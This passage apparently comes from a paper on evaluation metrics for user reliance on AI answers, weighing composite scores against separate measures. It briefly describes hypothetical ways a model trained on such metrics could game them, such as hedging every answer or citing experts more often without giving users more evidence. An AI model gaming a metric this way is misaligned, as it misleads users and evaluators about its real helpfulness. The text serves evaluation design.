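After measuring each model's acceptance rates, calibration scores and error-detection rates, a developer must decide whether to combine them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers have scored appropriate reliance as a sum of two rates, as a ratio and as a pair of separate numbers.

A single score lets a developer decide which of two models to release. With eight separate measures, people can usually find one that favors the model they already prefer, and committing to a formula in advance prevents this. To write the formula, the developer also has to state how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, Q's users accept 2 fewer wrong answers than P's but reject 47 more right ones, so Q is the better model only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 23.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

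However, one set of weights, and so one published ranking, won't suit every user. Someone asking about a drug dose would weigh the same two mistakes very differently from someone asking for a film recommendation. A total score can also hide a serious failure. Peh and colleagues cite a medical school where many students with high overall marks on a practical exam had missed actions essential to patient safety.

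Their own test therefore caps the mark for a serious failure, however well the candidate does elsewhere. Verí proposes similar rules for workplace tests, where strength in one area can't make up for failure in another, but acknowledges that nobody has validated them. Such limits can also be unfair when the sample is small. Suppose users may accept at most 20% of a model's wrong answers, and the model's true rate is exactly 20%. In a test with 50 wrong answers, the observed rate will usually fall between 9% and 31%, so whether the model passes will depend largely on luck.

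The share of wrong answers in a test matters more once developers train models to do well on the metric. Suppose that model P starts to hedge every answer, and that its users then accept 30% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, and 75% of its right ones instead of 95%. In a test where half of the answers are wrong, users accept 150 fewer wrong answers and 100 fewer right ones per 1,000 answers, so the hedging looks worthwhile. At P's real error rate of 2%, they accept 6 fewer wrong answers and 196 fewer right ones. An experiment with many added errors can therefore reward a model for sounding unsure unless the researcher weights the results to match the real error rate.

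When people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong, a profile makes this easy to notice because it shows the fall in accepted right answers next to the fall in accepted errors. A single score can work just as well if it penalizes both accepting errors and rejecting right answers, with realistic weights.

Hedging can sometimes help users, though. If accepting a wrong answer did 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, P's users would be better off with the hedging even at an error rate of 2%. A rule that penalised every drop in acceptance would then favour the more harmful, unhedged wording.

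Measures based on conversation logs have similar loopholes. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users were roughly twice as likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it contained a refusal. Rewarding visible checking could therefore produce a less helpful model. Chatbots in the same data appealed to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33%. If a transparency score treated the two as equal, a model could raise its score by mentioning experts more often, without giving users any more evidence to check.
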